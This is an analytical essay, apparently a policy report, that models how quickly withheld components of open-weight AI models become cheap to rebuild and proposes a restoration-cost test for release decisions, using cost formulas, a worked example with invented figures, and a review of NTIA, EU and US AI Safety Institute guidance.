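Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a faster rate. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then related that scale to training compute F:

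capability = k log F + b

Here k is how much additional compute helps and b is the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of

exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The value of k came from only three families of Llama models, and it differed greatly between them. The paper's range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

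They also assumed that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, because they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without important innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Together, the innovations they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than a hundredfold at small scale, far short of 22,000.

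Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold. The 3,360-fold estimate is a long extrapolation, since their biggest transformer had 29 million parameters.

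In his later article, Gundlach used the speedrun to estimate progress for small models. He found that compute requirements fell by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026 with the data held constant, and by about 2.2 a year when better data and better use of it are included.

The estimated rate of improvement depends heavily on the period used. METR (2026) reported in April that the contest's record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. That gain averages 6.5-fold a year over the 22 months in which contestants achieved it, but only 1.6-fold a year if spread over the seven years since GPT-2. The pace probably depended on how many people were trying, so a restoration that attracts a contest could become cheaper much faster than the long-run average.

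Contestants didn't need many new ideas either. METR classified each record by the origin of its main idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it another 3.0 times faster, and inventions another 1.6 times. Someone who reads the literature can therefore get most of the benefit without doing original research.

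Analysts disagree about how much of the progress comes from data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Taken at face value, its results mean that most of the progress came from better data. Gundlach puts more weight on how developers use data, and thinks that better quality alone was worth a factor of two to four. He adds that the filtered web text in Karpathy's 2024 run may simply resemble HellaSwag more closely than GPT-2's data did. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

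### Which rates apply to fine-tuning

Most of the cheap restorations used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Gundlach's 1.6-fold rate comes from runs of about that size, so it is a better starting point for estimating how fast they get cheaper than the sixfold rate, which describes the most capable models. The sixfold rate is more relevant to retraining a flagship model.

Even 1.6 may be too high for fine-tuning. Changes to the model's architecture contributed most to the speedrun, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded backbone has to keep its architecture. They also gain nothing from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, because the backbone is already a transformer. Better data and better optimisers (the rules for adjusting the weights) can still help. Fitting LLaVA-1.5's projector took 48 A100-hours in 2023 and 44 in a project published in 2026. This is one of the few repeated measurements,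 and it suggests that an unchanged recipe needs almost as much GPU time as before.

Better released parts often raise quality instead of lowering cost. For example, the same vision adapter recipe scored higher on GLM-5.3 than on GLM-5.2. There is no published rate for converting such gains into dollars.

Data written by another model has become much cheaper. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the price of output from the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. If LLaVA's GPT-4 text cost $1,580 in 2023, as assumed earlier, the same fall would bring that to about $26. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

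### Projecting a cost

If a cost C₀ keeps halving every h months, then after t months it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Setting this equal to a budget B gives the time until someone with that budget can afford the work:

t = h × log₂(C₀ / B)

The measured rates correspond to these halving times:

| What gets cheaper | Measured change | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed per dollar, 2019–2024 | About 10-fold in 5 years | 18 months |
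| Training compute for small models, same data | 1.6-fold a year | 18 months |
| The same, with better data | 2.2-fold a year | 11 months |
| Training compute for leading models | 6-fold a year (range 1 to 50) | 5 months (range 2 to never) |
| Text from a GPT-4-class model | 60-fold in 45 months | 8 months |
| Matching GPT-2, all causes | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |

If better chips and better methods each halve the cost of restoration every 18 months, together they halve it every nine months, because their effects multiply. For a small restoration, a reasonable guess is that the cost halves every 18 months if chip prices stay flat, and every nine months if they start to fall again.

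The next table applies both rates to earlier estimates of training compute. It uses the higher estimate for adding vision to gpt-oss-20b and both ends of the range for approximating Muse Wonder.

| Restoration | Starting cost | Budget | Wait if h = 9 months | Wait if h = 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision for gpt-oss-20b | $150,000 | $10,000 | 35 months | 70 months |
| Approximating Muse Wonder, efficient run | $8.4 million | $1 million | 28 months | 55 months |
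| Approximating Muse Wonder, inefficient run | $84 million | $1 million | 58 months | 115 months |

A tenfold error in the starting cost changes the wait by 3.3 halving times, or 30 months at the faster rate and 60 at the slower. Doubling the halving time h doubles the wait, whatever the starting cost. A developer who knows neither number well can't predict the date to within a few years.

### Sudden drops and floors

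The cost to most people drops sharply once someone publishes the missing part, as ACoderPassBy did with an encoder for MegaTTS 3. The formula leaves out this drop because it describes a smooth decline.

Gradual price falls make such a publication more likely because they increase the number of people who can afford the work. Suppose n groups can rebuild a component and each has a probability q of publishing it in any given month. The chance that it is still unpublished after t months is

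(1 − q)^(n × t)

If q, each group's monthly chance of publishing, is 5 percent, the chance that nobody has published after nine months is 63 percent with one group and 10 percent with five. This assumes that the groups decide independently, but some of the groups that replicated GPT-2 in 2019 talked to OpenAI and other researchers before deciding not to publish.

Other developers' open models can match a flagship's ability without anyone rebuilding it. Mozilla cites an average lag of about four months between the best closed models and open models of similar ability. That is much shorter than any wait in the table, so someone who wants Muse Wonder's general level of ability would do better to wait for another developer's release. The lag is an average over broad tests, so a particular skill may take longer to appear in an open model.

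Costs that don't shrink with compute set a floor. If labour and data cost L, the total is

C(t) = L + C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

and it never reaches a budget smaller than L. In the earlier estimate for Anole, compute including failed runs came to $80 and labour to at least $2,000. After three years of halving every nine months, compute would cost $5, but the total would fall only from $2,080 to $2,005. A restorer who needs specialist recordings or laboratory records faces a similar floor, because cheaper chips don't make those easier to get. Developers seldom help with this. Mozilla reviewed 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe.

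### Tools and AI labour in place of skill

Better tools can lower labour costs by reducing the hours and expertise the work requires. Morris's run on gpt-oss-20b took 768 GPU-hours, but with reliable software it might have taken about 16, even at a tenth of the European Commission's figure for chip speed. Algorithmic progress of 1.6-fold a year would take more than eight years to save as much.

Training software now often supports a model from the day it is released. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, PyTorch added it to TorchTitan, a training program that handles both LoRA and fine-tuning on long conversations. People restoring a component still need to know what to train and on which data. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 18 percent listed fine-tuning or customising as a difficulty with open models, and 27 percent listed the cost of computing.

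Hosted services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker handle running a model across many chips. They suit restorations that retrain existing weights, as Morris's did. Attaching a new encoder requires access to the model's internals, which a hosted service may not offer.

AI agents can replace some of the remaining skill. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of public models. On tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeed about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length doubles about every 3.6 months. The low estimate of the labour behind Anole was 40 hours. If restoration resembles METR's tasks, models would reach that length in about two months at this pace. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful, because a restorer can test the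 result and run the agent again.

The same models are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much restoration work is easy to check, such as whether a voice encoder reproduces a recording, but choices about what to try are harder to check. Morris got the idea of a low-rank patch after a conversation with an expert, and an agent might not have thought of it. AI labour therefore probably helps people following a published method more than it helps the first restorer.

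Agents also cost money to run. METR's July study compared what people and agents achieve in the speedrun for the same money. People achieved more than agents once the budget passed a threshold, which ranged from zero to $3,000 depending on the model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, whereas GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. Chip time for experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks a better set-up would use much less.

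Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger attempt. Over two weeks in spring 2026, two agents made about 10,000 training runs in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They used 14,000 H200-hours to lower the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2 percent improvement. Those hours would cost about $41,000 at $2.95 per GPU-hour, the late-2026 rental price of an H100. METR estimates that people would need about $5,000 of labour to gain 2 percent more speed, not counting their chip time.

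The speedrun is a hard test because people have already found the easy improvements. Few people have worked on a typical withheld component, so agents may do better there, as TrainExplorer's agents did when they turned base models into assistants.

Open models now have this ability too. On a later leaderboard from Prime Intellect, Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting program and the human record, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed 52 percent. Anthropic can refuse to let Fable 5 help someone rebuild a dangerous component, but Moonshot can't do the same with K3 because K3's weights are public.

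## Restoration cost as a test for release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. Restoration cost could provide a standard for deciding which parts of a model to publish. A developer would withhold a component only if, for as long as people need protection, rebuilding it would cost the relevant attackers more than they can or would spend.

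To apply the rule, the developer first chooses the quality at which the ability becomes harmful. Let C(t) be the lowest cost of reaching that quality t months after release, B the most that the attackers would spend, and T the number of months for which people need protection. The rule is then

C(t) > B for every t from 0 to T

If the cost starts at C₀ and halves every h months, the last month is the hardest to satisfy, so the condition becomes

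C₀ > B × 2^(T/h)

Suppose attackers have $10,000 and people need protection for three years. On release day, the component must cost more than $40,000 to rebuild if costs halve every 18 months, and more than $160,000 if they halve every nine months. Rebuilding vision for gpt-oss-20b would cost an estimated $15,000 to $150,000, so it might pass at the slower rate but would fail at the faster one.

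B is either what the attackers have or what the ability is worth to them, whichever is smaller. A fraudster who expects to make $2,000 from cloned voices won't pay $5,000 for an encoder. A terrorist group isn't looking for a profit, so its resources may be the only limit.

The rule tests whether withholding works, not whether the ability is safe to release. If a dangerous ability costs $12 to restore, publishing the missing component adds little danger because the rest of the model is already dangerous. The developer should assess the release as though it included the component, and may have to keep the whole model closed.

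### The case for the rule

Developers can measure restoration cost before a release by giving a team only the files they plan to publish, setting a budget, and comparing the result with the original. This needn't take long. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary rules for developers of the most capable models, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most safety evaluations. Chern and colleagues restored Chameleon's image output and published it within 14 working days.

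Having a team try to rebuild a withheld component gives stronger evidence against withholding than for it. If the team rebuilds it cheaply, withholding won't stop anyone with the same skill and budget, but if the team fails, someone else may still find a cheaper method.

The rule would also expose token withholding, where a developer leaves out a component that outsiders can easily replace. Anole cost an estimated $2,000 to $22,400, including labour. Meta could have found this out before releasing Chameleon, and would then have had to explain whom it expected the omission to stop.

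To choose B and T, a developer must state who the attackers are and how long the danger will last. Meta did not name the risks behind its decision on Chameleon, and ByteDance cited only "security issues". The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, recommends writing a threat profile before training. The profile identifies the attacker, the steps towards the harm, and how the model would help with each step. Applying the rule would add a budget and a time limit to that profile.

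### The first restorer

Once someone publishes a replacement, as ACoderPassBy did for MegaTTS 3, everyone else only has to download it. An attacker's budget then matters less than that of whoever is able and willing to publish, which could be a university group with no bad intentions.

Removing a published replacement is difficult, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) discusses in the *Background* chapter of its 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. A platform such as Hugging Face can take weights down, but people who have downloaded them can share them by other means. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

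The best reply is that fewer people will publish a dangerous ability than an image generator. Several of the groups that replicated GPT-2 kept their models private even though the danger was speculative. If five groups can rebuild a component and each has a 5 percent chance of publishing it in any month, the chance that it is still unpublished after nine months is 10 percent. If each group's monthly chance is half a percent, the chance that it is still unpublished is 80 percent after nine months and 41 percent after three years.

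That reply depends on the restorers recognising the danger. Someone who rebuilds a tool for designing weapons presumably knows what it is for, but a voice encoder or a vision adapter has many harmless uses, and the people who publish one may see it as ordinary research or a favour to other hobbyists. Most components that developers have withheld so far are of this second kind, so the first-restorer objection remains strong for them.

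### Permanent releases and falling costs

A developer can't recall released weights, so it can do little if restoration turns out to be cheaper than expected. NTIA expects that the gap between the resources needed to customise a model and those needed to train one will keep widening.

The factor 2^(T/h) allows for falling costs, but T and h are guesses. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a margin of safety, partly because attackers may learn new ways to misuse or augment a model after its release. It advises a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. With a margin m, the rule becomes

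C₀ > m × B × 2^(T/h)

Earlier cost estimates often differed by a factor of ten depending on how efficiently the restorer used the chips, so a margin of m = 10 would be a reasonable start. With that margin, a component would have to cost $400,000 to $1.6 million to rebuild to give three years of protection against attackers with $10,000. Few of the completed restorations cost that much, which suggests that developers who want a wide margin will rarely find a single component worth withholding.

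An exception is a component that depends on data outsiders can't easily get, such as unpublished laboratory results. If the data alone costs more than B, the component passes while the data stays private. The rule therefore favours withholding components whose value comes from scarce data over ones that are merely expensive to train.

Samwald and colleagues partly address this uncertainty by requiring developers who sign the Code to report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering a release safe would no longer hold. One such condition could be that someone publishes a working replacement for a withheld part. The developer couldn't undo the release, but it could warn the people most at risk and reconsider what to publish next.

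### When other open models have the ability

Withholding a component protects nobody if attackers can get the same ability from another open model. The comparison with what is already available is known as a marginal-risk test, and NTIA set three conditions for it. A risk of open weights counts as marginal only if

1. it is greater than the risk from similar models with closed weights;
2. it is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models;
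3. it comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

The third condition matters most for a withheld component. In the rule, C should be the cost of the cheapest way to get the ability, whether by rebuilding the component, downloading someone else's replacement or switching to another model. Chameleon would have failed the test even if restoring its image output had cost $1 million, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already public and scored higher on GenEval than Meta's withheld version.

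This argument can justify too many releases. NTIA adds that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. As Wallace and colleagues point out, each release in a series can pass this comparison while the danger keeps rising. Thinking Machines accepts part of the objection. It calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient", since the model may still make them easier to use.

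Samwald and colleagues restrict which models a developer may use for comparison. The Code allows lighter testing for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model. The Code assumes this only for the developer's own models and for models on which the developer has all the information a full assessment would need. A developer can't qualify for lighter testing merely by pointing to a dangerous model that another company has published.

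The Code's rules on theft are more lenient. A developer doesn't have to meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, whether or not anyone has judged that open-weight model safe.

### The value of a delay

Withholding may be worthwhile even if it works for only a few months. NTIA recommended that the US government track the "policymaking runway", the time between leading closed models gaining an ability and open models matching it. Mozilla estimated this lag in September 2026 from METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones did, and their task length doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag was

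5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months

Epoch AI's separate index gives a similar figure. The lag could shrink, because the length of tasks that open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months. If open and closed models both kept improving at their current rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla also found that the gap reopens with each new round of releases, so the lag is unlikely to shrink steadily.

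What four months are worth depends on the harm. Fraud is a continuing loss, so a delay of D months prevents D months of it. A group planning a single attack may simply wait. The delay then helps only if defences improve in the meantime. If they reduce the attack's chance of success from p₁ to p₂, the expected benefit is

(p₁ − p₂) × damage

Cybersecurity is the clearest case for a short delay, because defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses first. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. As Thinking Machines describes, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so they could prepare before the public got the model. The same delay is much less useful if a developer withholds a component without giving defenders any access. A short delay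 is probably also less useful against biological threats, because defences such as new vaccines usually take longer than four months to develop.

### A worked decision

The following example applies these arguments to two components, a voice encoder that would be useful for fraud and a module trained on unpublished laboratory records that helps plan biological experiments. All the figures are invented, though some are close to earlier estimates.

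| | Voice encoder | Laboratory module |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to rebuild at release | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Halving time | 9 months | 18 months |
| Attackers' budget | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Protection needed | 24 months | 36 months |
| Open substitute | In 4 months | None expected |
| Groups able to rebuild it | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that each publishes in a given month | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harm if attackers have it | $200,000 a month | $1 million a month |
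| Loss to legitimate users if withheld | $100,000 a month | $300,000 a month |

The monthly harm from the laboratory module is the expected value of a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) reports that AI developers and government AI institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern, but a reliable estimate of its probability is hard to find.

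To pass the rule without a safety margin, each component must cost more than

voice encoder: $5,000 × 2^(24/9) ≈ $31,700

laboratory module: $1 million × 2^(36/18) = $4 million

The encoder fails and the module passes. The next step is to estimate how long withholding would actually work. Let D be the month when protection ends for a predictable reason: attackers can afford the work, a substitute appears, or people no longer need protection. If n groups each have a monthly chance q of publishing, the expected number of protected months is

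Σ (1 − q)^(n × t), summed from t = 1 to D

Attackers could afford to rebuild the voice encoder after 18 months, but the substitute arrives after four, so D is 4. With five groups that might publish, the expected protection is 2.2 months, which prevents about $440,000 of fraud. Withholding the encoder for the full two years would cost legitimate users $2.4 million, while withholding it for four months would cost them $400,000, roughly the same as the fraud prevented.

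For the laboratory module, D is the full 36 months, since attackers couldn't afford to rebuild it until month 42. Withholding it is clearly better on these figures, because the expected protection is about 30 months, worth $30 million, while legitimate users lose $10.8 million.

The result depends heavily on how willing the restorers are to publish. If each group had a 5 percent chance of publishing each month instead of 0.5 percent, the expected protection from withholding the module would fall to nine months, worth $9 million. Withholding it for three years would then cost more than it saved. The developer could limit the loss by releasing the module once someone else had published a replacement, unless the original worked so much better that releasing it would add to the danger.

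The rule requires protection for the whole period, so it doesn't count partial protection. If the cost of rebuilding the module halved every nine months instead, attackers could afford to rebuild it after 21 months, and the module would fail the test. Yet withholding it would still provide about 19 months of expected protection, worth $19 million, for the same $10.8 million loss. The rule is therefore better suited to screening out useless restrictions than to making the final decision.

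The harm estimate is the weakest input. The calculation assumes a 1 in 10,000 monthly chance of an attack, and withholding the module would stop being worthwhile if that chance were below about 1 in 28,000. Probably no one can currently tell those two probabilities apart. Restoration cost is easier to measure than harm, but a developer needs estimates of both to decide whether to withhold the module.

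### What official guidance covers

Official guidance on open models covers later modification at length but has little on rebuilding withheld parts. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor risks and keep the option to act later. It suggested choosing indicators for each risk, with thresholds that would prompt a response. Its list of ways people customise open models includes fine-tuning, compressing and pruning the weights, and merging several models, but not attaching a new encoder or decoder. NTIA does recognise that a developer may publish a base model and keep a customised version closed.

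The U.S. AI Safety Institute comes closer to a restoration-cost test. It advises developers to compare their testers' skill, time and resources with those of a real attacker and to allow for any shortfall. Its suggested safeguards include limiting access to a model's particularly risky features, which could cover withholding a component. It also uses the term "unauthorized access" for obtaining, without permission, information that substantially helps someone recreate a model or its capabilities.

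That definition covers rebuilding only from information the restorer wasn't meant to have, and a restorer who downloads Mistral's decoder has Mistral's permission. A developer could therefore follow the guidance and protect the encoder's weights from theft without checking how much the published decoder reveals about those weights.

The Code by Samwald and colleagues requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, to a degree that suits how the developer releases its model. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario. The Code also lists the ability to process several kinds of input, such as images and sound, as a possible source of risk. None of these provisions mentions rebuilding a withheld part, but the drafters wanted readers to interpret the Code according to its purpose. If a realistic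 attacker would add vision to a text-only model, testers arguably have to test the model with vision too.

EU rules also apply to people who modify a model, but hardly any restorer would have to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Those duties are then usually limited to documenting the change. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold.

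A threshold of one third of the original training compute is high compared with the earlier cases. For Chameleon, it would be about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 560,000 times what Anole used. For gpt-oss-20b, it would be about 70,000 GPU-hours, while adding vision took an estimated 5,200 before reinforcement learning. Even growing OLMo from 1 to 2.9 billion parameters took about 30 percent of the original compute, which is just under the threshold.

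When the original compute is unknown, the thresholds are fixed at a third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The illustrative attempt to approximate Muse Wonder, at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed the higher threshold. If Muse Spark Open counts as a systemic-risk model, whoever made that attempt would have to meet all the duties for such models. The threshold therefore applies to people who come close to retraining a model, but not to those whose restorations use little compute, which are the ones that make withholding ineffective.

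Developers' own frameworks are harder to describe because they change often. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, dated July 2025. By October 2026, Meta had used two other names for its rules. The April 2026 version covered new input and output types only when Meta itself added them. A published restoration budget would be more useful if the developer committed to keeping it in later versions or explaining any change.

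### Releasing in stages

A developer has options between publishing a component and withholding it indefinitely. Thinking Machines argues for widening access in stages and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each one. A release might begin with a small group of users who can only send prompts, then expand to monitored public access and hosted fine-tuning, and finally to downloadable weights. The developer can stop at any stage.

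Each group can contribute something before the next one gets access. Defenders can repair weaknesses or fine-tune the model to detect misuse. Safety researchers can study its internal workings, which is how they discovered that training a model to refuse requests provides only shallow protection. Monitored public use can reveal kinds of misuse the developer didn't expect. Thinking Machines acknowledges that every expansion also gives more people a chance to misuse the model.

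The same approach could work for a single component. Mistral already offers voice cloning through a paid service without publishing the encoder. It could give banks and makers of fake-speech detectors early access, watch for fraud, and use what it learned to decide whether to publish the encoder. Records of actual misuse would also provide a better estimate of harm than the invented figures above.

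The official texts all include some form of staged release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance suggests offering a model through a hosted service before publishing its weights. Samwald and colleagues list delaying the release of weights as an example safeguard, and NTIA considered requiring staged release.

Staged release can make a withheld component cheaper to rebuild, because people with access to it can use its outputs as training examples, as they could with ByteDance's encoded voices. A developer should therefore estimate the restoration cost again before each stage, using everything outsiders will be able to collect.

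The other weakness is speed. NTIA cites research suggesting that studying a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so if a developer spends a year on its stages, a rival will probably publish a model with similar abilities before it finishes.
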